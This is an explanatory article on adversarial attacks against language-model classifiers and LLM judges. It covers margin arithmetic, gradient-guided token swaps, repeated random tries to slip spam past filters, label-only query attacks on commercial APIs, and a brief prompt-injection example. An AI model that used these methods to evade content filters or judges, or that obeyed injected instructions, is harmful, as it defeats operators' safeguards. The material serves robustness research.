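# Adversarial noise and token-level attacks on language model classifiers, and how far they transfer between models

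## How language models classify text, and what an attack on them is

A language model classifier is a language model that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative. Companies use these classifiers to filter mail and route messages. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who writes that a firm charged them twice. A program has to decide which team should get the message and how urgent it is. Researchers also use language models to grade other models' answers, which is classification into classes such as "correct" and "incorrect".

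An adversarial attack on a classifier makes a small change to the input that turns a correct classification into an incorrect one without changing the correct label. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) also requires that a human annotator fail to notice the change. Much of the work on text is less strict and also counts noticeable changes. For example, ten strange tokens added to the end of a spam email are easy to spot, but the email is still spam, so the attack has succeeded if the filter now lets it through.

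### From a review to a label

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, parts of words, characters or bytes) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer might cut the review "The plot drags but the cast is superb." into nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. In most current models, each position draws on the positions before it, so the vector at the last position can carry information about the whole review.

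One way to classify text from that last vector is to add a trained classification head, a small matrix that multiplies the vector to produce one logit, or raw score, for each class. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, write this as $z = Ws + b$, where $s$ is the last vector, $W$ has one row per class and $b$ holds one constant per class. The head replaces the much larger matrix that would otherwise score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes a head for a small Qwen3 model that outputs one score per candidate answer and adds only 1,024 trainable numbers. Training on labelled examples sets the head's numbers and often adjusts the rest of the model as well. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used 20,000 examples per task.

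Suppose the head gives our review these logits (the numbers are invented): negative 1.1, neutral 0.3, positive 2.0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

That gives 0.26 for negative, 0.11 for neutral and 0.63 for positive, so the program outputs the label "positive". The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, here 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. If a typo in "superb" shifts the logits to 1.6, 0.4 and 1.5, the margin falls to −0.1, the probability of "positive" drops to 0.41, and the label changes to "negative". Any attack on this classifier has to push the margin below zero.

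Some operators set a threshold other than 0.50. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns against keeping that default without checking that it suits the task. With two classes, a filter that blocks mail only when the probability of spam exceeds 0.9 needs a margin above ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. A spam email with a margin of 2.5 then gets through if an attack lowers its margin by about 0.3.

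A model can also classify with no new head at all, through a comparison of label words. The prompt contains the review and a question, say whether the review is positive, and stops where the answer should begin. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and a program picks out those for "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula, in which $q$ is the next-token probability and each sum runs over the tokens that express that verdict:

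$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{\text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{\text{no}} q(v)}$$

If the spellings of "yes" hold 0.52 of the probability and the spellings of "no" hold 0.28, the result is 0.52/0.80 = 0.65. The other 0.20 is on unrelated tokens and is ignored. This ratio can mislead, because 0.02 against 0.01 also gives about two thirds, even though the two answers hold only 3% of the probability. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore records the total probability on the two answers and excludes from its comparisons any condition where that total is below 30%. Labels of several tokens introduce a separate bias. The probability of "very positive" is a product of two numbers below one, so it tends to be smaller than that of a one-word label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this bias by normalising for length.

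The two designs may be about equally accurate. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained some models with a classification head and others to produce the label as text, and found no statistically significant difference between the best model of each kind on two sets of patents.

The remaining form is a written verdict. The model writes text, which may begin with reasoning, and a program searches the text for the decision. People call a model that evaluates answers this way an LLM judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a score for a single response, a choice between two responses, and a score relative to a reference answer. Logits still determine every token the judge writes, but the final text does not show how close the decision was. *Auditing the Judge* describes the verdict as a one-bit version of the probability behind it. An edit could lower a judge's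 probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, and someone who reads only the verdicts would probably not notice.

A language model's written verdict can differ from the one implied by its first-token probabilities. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested five small open judges that had to pick the better of two responses and answer with one character. Three judges from the Qwen3 family did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs in one benchmark. For 924 such cases, the researchers compared the first-token probabilities of the two verdicts anyway, then swapped the order of the responses. The preferred response changed in 89.7% of cases, nearly always because this method favoured whichever response came first. When the judges could finish writing, their preference changed in 47.5% of cases. Overall accuracy barely moved in most conditions, so a developer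 could easily miss the discrepancy. Anyone measuring whether a small change flips a judge's verdict therefore has to state which of the two readings flipped.

A newer group of products returns probabilities instead of text. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these "System-1" models, including Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and the Decisions API, which OpenAI opened to all developers in October 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Jev answered 72.6% of the benchmark's non-agentic questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for GPT-6 Luna, a fast general model, and 81.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering and costs far more. System-1 models are meant for high-volume sorting, and they give customers a probability with each label, as a trained head does.

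### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. One way to sort perturbations is by the unit they alter. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) cover much of this range in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They replace characters at random or with their neighbours on the keyboard, replace whole tokens or words, swap words for synonyms, and shuffle the tokens within a stretch of text.

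Because the model receives only tokens, editing characters can also change the token sequence. A tokenizer that holds "superb" as one token may split "supreb" into two or three, so a typo that a human reader easily corrects can give the model a different sequence of a different length. Replacing one token with another keeps the length the same. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the tokenization changes but the visible text does not. An outsider who can only submit plain text usually has no direct way to make such a change.

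Formatting changes leave the words being judged unchanged. They include changes to line breaks, capital letters, bullet marks, the order of the options and their labels. Even the labels can affect how a model responds. When Villuri and colleagues relabelled two responses from X and Y to 1 and 2, the share of pairs on which the Qwen3-8B judge began its answer with a verdict rose from 51% to 68%.

Perturbations also differ in how they are produced. Random noise, such as ordinary typos, is produced without regard to the model's response. A searched attack is a perturbation that someone chose by testing or computing its effect on a model. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. Howe and colleagues' RandomToken baseline adds ten random tokens to the end of a text, checks the model's classification, and draws ten new tokens until the model errs or the limit on tries is reached. Each draw is random,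 but keeping the one that works makes this a crude search. Chan and colleagues use a cleaner control. For every token their attack replaces, they also try a random token in the same position and compare the damage. This separates the effect of choosing the token well from the effect of replacing a token at all.

A universal trigger is a single token sequence, found by search, that causes errors on many inputs, unlike a suffix tailored to one email. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found its triggers on one set of texts and applied them to a fresh set, where accuracy dropped by a similar amount. An attacker can therefore run the search once and reuse the trigger on new inputs.

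All of this assumes that the correct answer does not change, which is doubtful for word swaps. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged the sentiment of texts from nine word-based attacks. They gave the original label to 88.78% of the unmodified texts and 71.86% of the attacked ones, and for two of the attacks they did little better than chance. If people also read the altered review as negative, the classifier has made no mistake. Success rates for such attacks are therefore too high by some amount, unless someone has checked the texts. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that the added tokens could not change the correct answer, and inspected samples by hand for the others.

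In prompt injection, the text being classified contains an instruction to the model. For example, a reviewer could write in the review that the model should answer "positive". This works when the model follows text that it was only supposed to classify. A human who reads an adversarial perturbation finds a typo, a stray symbol or gibberish rather than an instruction. Injection is mainly a worry for classifiers that take their task from a prompt, since a model with a trained head outputs only class scores. The two attacks can overlap, because a search over tokens can land on words that look like a label or a command, but they call for different explanations and mostly for different defences.

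### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. An attacker with the full model can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible token swap would raise or lower the margin. The literature calls this white-box access and anything less black-box access. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's probabilities, and decision-based ones, which use only its labels. Only a score-based attacker can tell that an edit helped before the label changes.

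An attack can succeed using only the classifier's labels, though. *TextDecepter* (2020) reports a label-only attack on Google's commercial text classification service that cut its accuracy on movie reviews from 76.4% to 16.7% while changing about a tenth of the words. The method needed roughly 6 to 10 queries per word, so a 215-word review would take about 1,300 to 2,150 queries. Chen and colleagues paid about five US cents per thousand requests to Jev. At that price, attacking the review would cost around ten cents, if the provider did not intervene.

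Commercial services differ in how much they reveal about a model's output probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* works with one API that exposes log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, and Villuri and colleagues used only open models because the leading commercial judges do not expose logits. Decision services do return a probability for each option, since that is their product.

An attacker may also have no access to the target model before the attempt. The attacker then builds the attack on a source model, perhaps a downloaded open one, and hopes it also works on the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call the source model a surrogate in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*.

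### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels 200 reviews and gets 180 right. An attacker then runs an attack on those 180 and flips 45 of them.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 45 of 180 | 25% |
| Accuracy under attack | 135 of 200 | 67.5% |
| Transfer rate, if 18 of the 45 also fool a target model | 18 of 45 | 40% |

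The attack success rate excludes the 20 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack. Howe and colleagues explain that an error on an attacked text that the model would have misclassified anyway may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Counting such errors can inflate the rate substantially. Their smallest model scored as low as 60.9% at judging which of two responses is more helpful, so if every wrong answer counted, an attack that changed nothing would have a 39% success rate.

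Not all papers count this way, so two papers can publish different figures for identical behaviour. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* divides wrong predictions by all adversarial examples. If the attacker in the example had included the 20 misclassified reviews and left them wrong, that rule would give 65 of 200, or 32.5%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the attack success rate. The 25% success rate in the table gives an adversarial accuracy of 75%, well above the 67.5% of reviews that the model still classifies correctly.

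Counting only the inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack makes success rates harder to compare between models. A weak model gets mostly the easy texts right, so its success rate is measured on an easier set than a strong model's. Accuracy under attack uses the same 200 reviews for both models, which is a good reason to report it as well.

The transfer rate should also count only texts that the target classified correctly before the attack. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" as the number of adversarial examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the source, and their formula does not require the target to have been right about the original text. Suppose the target had already misclassified the original versions of 4 of the 18 reviews that fooled both models. The attack did not cause those 4 errors, and dropping them from both counts lowers the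 rate from 18 of 45 (40%) to 14 of 41 (34%).

These figures mean little without the attacker's budget. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* points out that a model looks more robust when the attacker gets fewer queries, and that the field had no established protocol for such tests.

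## How a small edit moves the output probabilities

### The arithmetic of a flip

With two classes, the probability of the correct one depends only on the margin $z$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the numerator gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a filter assigns a spam email a margin of 2.2, which makes the probability of spam 0.90. A spammer then makes three edits, which lower the margin by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

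| Stage | Margin | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| After one edit | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| After two edits | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| After three edits | −0.1 | 0.475 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the email now gets through. The first edit lowered the probability by 7 points and the last by 19, although the last moved the margin only a third further. This is because a small change in the margin changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.09 times at $p = 0.90$ and 0.25 times at $p = 0.50$.

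When a classifier is very confident, its output probabilities can hide an attack's early progress. At a margin of 9.2 the probability is 0.9999, and an edit that reduces the margin by 0.6 lowers the probability to 0.9998. A service that rounds to three decimals would return 1.000 both times. An attacker who gets unrounded probabilities can recover the margin as $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and measure each edit's full effect.

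The same arithmetic applies to comparing label words. If each verdict is a single token, the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack that minimises the margin. Against models that classify from a prompt, the attack computes the margin from the label words' next-token probabilities. A gap between probabilities differs in size from a gap between logits, but both are zero when the two labels are equally likely.

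A flip can also be described geometrically. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, divide the space of last vectors into regions, one for each most likely next token. In their plot of a slice of this space for a small Qwen model, the vector for "The quick brown fox" lies in the region for "jumps". An edit changes the verdict if it moves the last vector across a border. For a trained head, the distance to the border between two classes is the margin divided by the length of the difference between their rows in $W$. The last vector may therefore have to move much further to flip one classifier than to flip another with the same margin.

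### Estimating an edit's effect

An attacker with the full model can estimate the effect of every single-token swap from one gradient calculation. Finding the best swap by testing each one would take about 655,000 runs of the model for a text with ten replaceable positions and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token $a$, meaning the vector that the model looks up for it, and let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to that vector. For a small change $\delta$ in the vector, the margin changes by about $g \cdot \delta$. Replacing $a$ with another token $t$ changes the vector by $e_t - e_a$, so

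$$\Delta z \approx g \cdot (e_t - e_a)$$

In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors, suppose $g = (2, -1)$ and the current token sits at (0.4, 0.1). A candidate at (0.1, 0.5) changes the vector by (−0.3, 0.4), so the estimated effect is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0. A candidate at (0.5, 0.2) gives 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, which would make the classifier slightly more confident. The attacker computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary and tries the tokens with the most negative values.

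The estimate follows a straight line from the current token, while the true margin curves. The difference hardly matters for a tiny step, but an attacker has to jump to another token. An experiment by Chan and colleagues gives an idea of the error. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in GPT-2's input to make the model predict the text as badly as possible. The average loss per token rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.91 when they considered only the top-ranked candidate at each position, and to 11.65 when they ran the model on the 100 top-ranked candidates and kept the most damaging. The gain per extra candidate fell from about 0.22 between one and five candidates to 0.01 between 50 and 100. So the gradient seems to rank good swaps near the top, but it doesn't reliably rank the best one first. However, the experiment measured loss over a whole text, and a classifier's margin could behave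 differently.

The formula also requires one new vector to replace one old one. It does not apply to a typo that splits a one-token word into three tokens, because two of the new vectors have no counterpart in the original text. Attackers who edit characters therefore usually have to run the model to see the effect.

Several edits together cause a further problem, because their effects do not simply add up. For two edits $A$ and $B$,

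$$\Delta z(A, B) = \Delta z(A) + \Delta z(B) + I(A, B)$$

where $I$ is whatever the two separate measurements miss. Suppose a review's only word of praise is "superb". Once a typo has made it unrecognisable, another typo in the same word may achieve nothing, so $I$ cancels the second edit's effect. In a review with two words of praise, the model might get by on either one. Each typo then looks harmless alone, and the pair flips the label. The three edits in the spam example were worth 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in that order, and in another order they could have had different values.

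Abad Rocamora and colleagues deal with this by rescoring every position after each edit. Their method is greedy: it keeps the best single edit at each step and never goes back, so it can miss a pair of edits that only works together. Checking all combinations is impractical, because their bound allows a text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 60 up to about 12,000 variants one edit away, 150 million within two edits and 2 trillion within three. They also cite a proof that finding the best attack on text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as texts get longer. This result applies to the worst case, but an attacker can use any edit that flips the label, and a greedy search may find one quickly.

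### Random noise and repeated tries

The gradient also explains why random noise is usually a weak attack. If an edit moves a token's vector by a small, fixed distance, the margin falls most when the move is directly against the gradient. A random move achieves only a fraction of that drop, equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

To find the typical fraction, turn the axes so that the first one points in the best direction. The fraction is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. If the vector has $d$ coordinates, their squares add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. A typical coordinate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For large $d$ the coordinate is close to normally distributed, which gives an average size of

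$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

With $d = 4096$, a common vector length for models of about 7 billion parameters, this is 1.2%. Half the time, the move raises the margin instead of lowering it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) derives the same average as part of a theorem on transfer between models. By its formula, the chance that a random direction has even 10% of the best direction's effect is below 3 in a billion.

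Adding edits strengthens a chosen attack more than it strengthens random noise. Ten equally effective chosen edits lower the margin ten times as much as one if their effects add together. The effects of ten random edits partly cancel out, so together they typically have only about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the effect of one.

Real token swaps do not fit this calculation very well. The random replacements that Chan and colleagues tried did far more than 1.2% of the damage done by their searched ones. One likely reason is that every replacement also removes a token. If "superb" was raising the margin, almost any replacement will lower it. Another is that much of the variance in a model's vectors lies along a few directions, according to findings cited by Meyer and colleagues. If the useful variation filled only 100 dimensions, the calculated average would be 8% instead of 1.2%.

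The attacker is also unlikely to find a token that lies exactly in the ideal direction. If 65,536 tokens pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of them would achieve about 7% of the ideal effect. That is still more than five times the average token's effect, and the attacker finds the best token by trying many.

This is why repeated random tries are so much stronger than random noise. If one try flips a label with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent tries flips it is

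$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each altered copy of an email independently has a 1% chance of changing the classifier's label, the chance that at least one of 200 copies does so is 87%. The chance reaches 50% at 69 copies and 99% at 459. Someone who tests the classifier with one typo-ridden copy of each email could therefore report that 99% of its labels survive, even though a spammer who sends 200 copies usually gets one through.

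The calculation assumes that each email has a 1% chance of flipping on every try. But the average over many emails can also be 1% if one email in a hundred flips under almost any noise and the other 99 never flip. In that case, 200 tries succeed on 1% of emails, the same as one try. To predict how well repeated tries will work, a tester has to perturb the same email many times.

The margin also has a large effect on the number of tries needed. If random edits shift the margin by normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero, an email whose margin is 2.33 standard deviations flips on 1% of tries. Doubling the margin lowers the chance to less than 2 in a million, and an attacker then needs roughly 400,000 tries for an even chance of success.

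An attacker who can see the margin can find useful edits one at a time and keep each one. Suppose that each of the three edits to the spam email turns up once in 20 random tries. Finding them one at a time then takes about 60 tries on average, while drawing all three at once takes about 8,000.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use the same arithmetic to test which outputs a model can produce. They ask how many random inputs a tester needs before every output with probability at least $p$ has probably appeared. With $N$ possible outputs and a permitted error of $\delta$, the answer is

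$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

For two labels, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the test needs 368 inputs. If 368 random variants of an email all keep its label, the tester can be 95% confident that variants drawn this way change the label less than 1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester chose. It gives no protection against a spammer who searches for rare inputs.

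### Three routes from an edit to the label

The margin measures how much an edit matters but doesn't show what happened inside the model. Three explanations are plausible, with different amounts of evidence for each.

A typo can split a word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. In training, the model may have learned to link the single token for "superb" with praise, but after a typo it has to recover the meaning from fragments. Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's internal vectors on clean and altered text and found the least similarity for replaced characters and keyboard typos. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because a typo that adds tokens shifts every later token, and the comparison then pairs vectors for different words. The researchers warn that their figures mix this misalignment with real changes in the model's processing. A cleaner test would split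 an unchanged word into different tokens and measure how far the margin moves.

**Attention to inserted text.** In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can see, and the weights add up to 1. Anything inserted takes weight away from the rest. The layer gives every visible token a score, raises $e$ to that score and divides by the total. If the original tokens contribute $g$ to the total and each of $k$ inserted tokens contributes $a$, the inserted text gets the share

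$$\frac{ka}{g + ka}$$

Suppose a review has nine tokens that all score 0. Each contributes $e^0 = 1$, so their total, $g$, is 9. An inserted token that also scores 0 gets a tenth of the attention. If it scores 3, it contributes $e^3 \approx 20$ and gets 69%, leaving 31% for the original review. A model has many such layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights, so the inserted token can dominate one average without changing the label.

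Researchers have measured shifts in attention, but not their effect on labels. Chan and colleagues recorded how widely each of GPT-2's 144 heads spread its attention before and after they altered 30% of the text. Attention tended to spread out more in heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it (correlations of 0.27 to 0.61, depending on the perturbation). The correlation was negative for heads that mostly attend to the previous token, reaching −0.67 when the researchers shuffled tokens. They also restored one head's output from the clean run while the model processed altered text. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired more of the damage (correlations of 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones). These are correlations across heads in a small, old model that was predicting text, and the researchers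 changed or reordered tokens instead of inserting new ones. We don't yet know how often inserted text flips a label by drawing attention away from the evidence.

A model that classifies reviews by answering "yes" or "no" usually gives one of these words a higher probability even when the prompt contains no review. An edit might change this bias without changing how the model processes the review. For example, a run of cheerful punctuation could make "yes" more likely after any text. One could test this conjecture by putting the same edit into a prompt with no review and measuring how much the gap between the two words' probabilities changes. If it changes as much as it did with the review present, the edit has shifted the bias.

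One edit can also act in several of these ways. For example, a typo that splits a word adds tokens, and the added tokens take up some of the attention weight.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply control theory, the mathematical study of how inputs steer a system, to language models. They hold a piece of text fixed and let a controller add up to $k$ tokens. An output is reachable if some choice of those tokens makes the model produce that output when the model always picks its most likely next token. In these terms, a classifier is vulnerable on a spam email if the wrong label is reachable through edits that leave the email spam.

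Their theorem covers one self-attention layer and gives a condition under which no choice of $k$ tokens can produce a target output. The layer's output at each position is a sum of two parts, one from the fixed text and one from the controller's tokens. The fixed text's part usually points partly away from the target, and the controller's part has to cancel that component exactly. Adding tokens helps in two ways, since it shrinks the fixed text's share of attention to $g/(g + ka)$ and raises the controller's to $ka/(g + ka)$. Both shares have the same denominator, which cancels when one compares the two parts. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

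$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M$$

Here $Y_\perp$ is the component of the layer's output, computed on the fixed text alone, that is perpendicular to the target. $e^{\alpha}$ is an upper limit on $a$, and $\sigma_v M$ is an upper limit on the length of the vector that one controller token can contribute. With $g = 9$, $e^{\alpha} = 20$ and $\sigma_v M = 1$, one token can cancel a component of length at most 2.2, and two tokens can cancel at most 4.4. The limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which fits the intuition that longer insertions give an attacker more control.

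This is a weak guarantee for a classifier. The theorem can show that an output is unreachable, but an output it doesn't rule out may still be unreachable. The limit $e^{\alpha}$ grows so fast that the theorem rules out almost nothing when $\alpha$ is large. The theorem also concerns exact vectors in a single layer, while an attacker only has to push one logit above another after dozens of layers. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to several layers as an open problem.

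They ran experiments on three whole models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
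| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46% | not tested | not tested |

The top row is the least surprising, since a model often favours the true next token already. The bottom row is more surprising because nearly half of arbitrary tokens were reachable, and in some cases four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A target's original probability also poorly predicted how many tokens it took to reach it. All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

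The middle row is probably the closest to a classifier that compares label words, since both words should be fairly likely after a question that asks for one of them. But the models were general text predictors with no classification task, and the search could put any tokens in front of the passage without having to preserve its meaning. A spammer usually controls only the email, which may come after the operator's instructions. The results suggest that short strings can have a very large effect on next-token probabilities, but they don't measure how often a label would flip.

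A later review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), presents the prompts already found as a lower bound on what is reachable and the theorem as an upper bound. But the two bounds do not yet apply to the same system, because the prompts come from whole models and the theorem covers one layer.

Other theoretical work mostly concerns what is possible in principle. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a finite-size transformer exists that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, but not that any trained model is such a transformer. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that a suitable input embedding can in principle make a modern transformer produce any sentence. This assumes that someone can set the embedding vectors directly, and the paper notes that its theorems do not directly apply to prompt-based attacks.

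Meyer and colleagues prove a limit on which outputs prompts can produce. A model computes with finite precision, so it can distinguish only a finite number of prompts of a given length, and it cannot have more outputs than that. The longest output that a prompt can produce therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and beyond a certain length almost all sequences are unreachable. This explains why models fail to copy very long texts. The limit does little to protect a spam filter, because its model has only two outputs of one token each.

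Most of these results concern whether a suitable input exists, but ordinary requests can fail even when one does. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told each model after every attempt how far off it was. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns from at least 90% of starting conversations. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. A model can therefore be hard to steer with a plain request and still change its output sharply when given a few tokens that only a search would find.

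## Experiments with random noise, typos and formatting

Every deployed classifier receives text with typos and messy formatting, even when nobody is attacking it. Experiments that make random changes, without searching for the most damaging ones, measure how much these everyday errors affect classifiers. They also provide a baseline for attacks, since an attack's search is useless if the changes it finds do no more damage than random typos.

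In an influential early test, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk found that machine translation got much worse on text with either real human misspellings or artificial ones. People can usually understand such text with little trouble. Current language models are far more capable than those translation systems, but researchers still test them with the same kinds of noise.

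### Random tokens against chosen ones

Chan and colleagues took 300 passages from Wikipedia and altered them with six kinds of noise. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. Their main measure was the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For each token in a passage, one takes the probability that the model gave it after reading the tokens before it, and then the negative of that probability's natural logarithm. The NLL is the average over all $T$ tokens:

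$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A model that always gave the next token a probability of 1 would score 0, and higher scores mean worse predictions. The smallest GPT-2 scored 3.92 on the clean passages, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-3.92}$, or about 2%, per token. Its scores on altered text were:

| Noise | 5% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
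|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

The table is a poor guide to which kind of noise does the most harm. Character noise looks the worst by far at 5%, but the rates aren't equivalent, because changing 5% of the characters affects far more than 5% of the words. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a $1 - 0.95^5$ = 23% chance of containing at least one error. The scores for character noise also drop as the rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the text gets harder to read. A likely reason is that heavy noise breaks words into short fragments, and one of a few dozen characters is easier to guess than one of many thousands of words.

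A second experiment measured how much a search adds. The researchers picked positions at random and compared gradient-chosen tokens there with random ones.

| Text given to GPT-2 | NLL | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.92 | 2.0% |
| 5% random tokens | 4.81 | 0.81% |
| 5% chosen tokens | 5.38 | 0.46% |
| 30% random tokens | 8.52 | 0.020% |
| 30% chosen tokens | 11.03 | 0.0016% |

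The chosen tokens raised the NLL about 1.6 times as much as the random ones at both rates. They also raised it more in the other five models, and the gap across all six was 0.53 to 0.65 at the lower rate and 1.2 to 2.5 at the higher one. An attacker could probably raise it further by also looking for the most vulnerable positions, since this search chose only the replacement tokens.

The NLL as defined includes the inserted tokens, which are hard to predict regardless of their effect on the rest of the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and no model can average below ln(50,257) ≈ 10.8 on tokens drawn uniformly at random from it. Replacing 5% of the tokens with such random ones therefore adds at least 0.05 × (10.8 − 3.9) ≈ 0.35 to the NLL, even if the model predicts everything else as well as before. That is about two fifths of the rise from 3.92 to 4.81.

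The experiment measured how much the noise disrupted prediction, not how often it flipped labels, and the two can behave quite differently. Noise could make a model much worse at predicting the next word of a review while the model still rates "positive" well above "negative". Deleting the word "not" might hardly change the NLL and still flip the label.

### From garbled text to wrong labels

Typos seem to harm classification less than tasks that need several steps of reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests models on XNLI, where they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen models were nearly as accurate on XNLI with 10% noise as without it. OLMo models, trained mostly on one language, lost less than 10 points even at the highest noise level. On multilingual maths problems,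 Qwen's accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% when the noise rate reached 70%. One likely reason is that a classifier only has to score the correct label above the others, while misreading a single number can make a calculation wrong.

Typos reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on sorting requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typos, but the researchers used only one random set of typos, so a different set could change which model ranks first.

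Tokenization probably explains part of the difference. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that very different models decline along nearly the same curve when noise affects whole words, but along separate curves when it affects characters. Dropping a word leaves the other tokens mostly intact, while one wrong letter makes the tokenizer split the word differently. The training objective also mattered. Eight text encoders responded to noise in widely different ways at first, but followed a common curve after brief contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors.

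*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It inserted a visible letter throughout a text, and accuracy fell to 3.2% with single insertions, oddly lower than with double insertions. The researchers noticed that the tokenizer was merging the inserted letters with their neighbours. When they forced it to treat every character as a separate token, the anomaly disappeared. The visible text was the same in both runs, so the merging must have caused the extra drop in accuracy.

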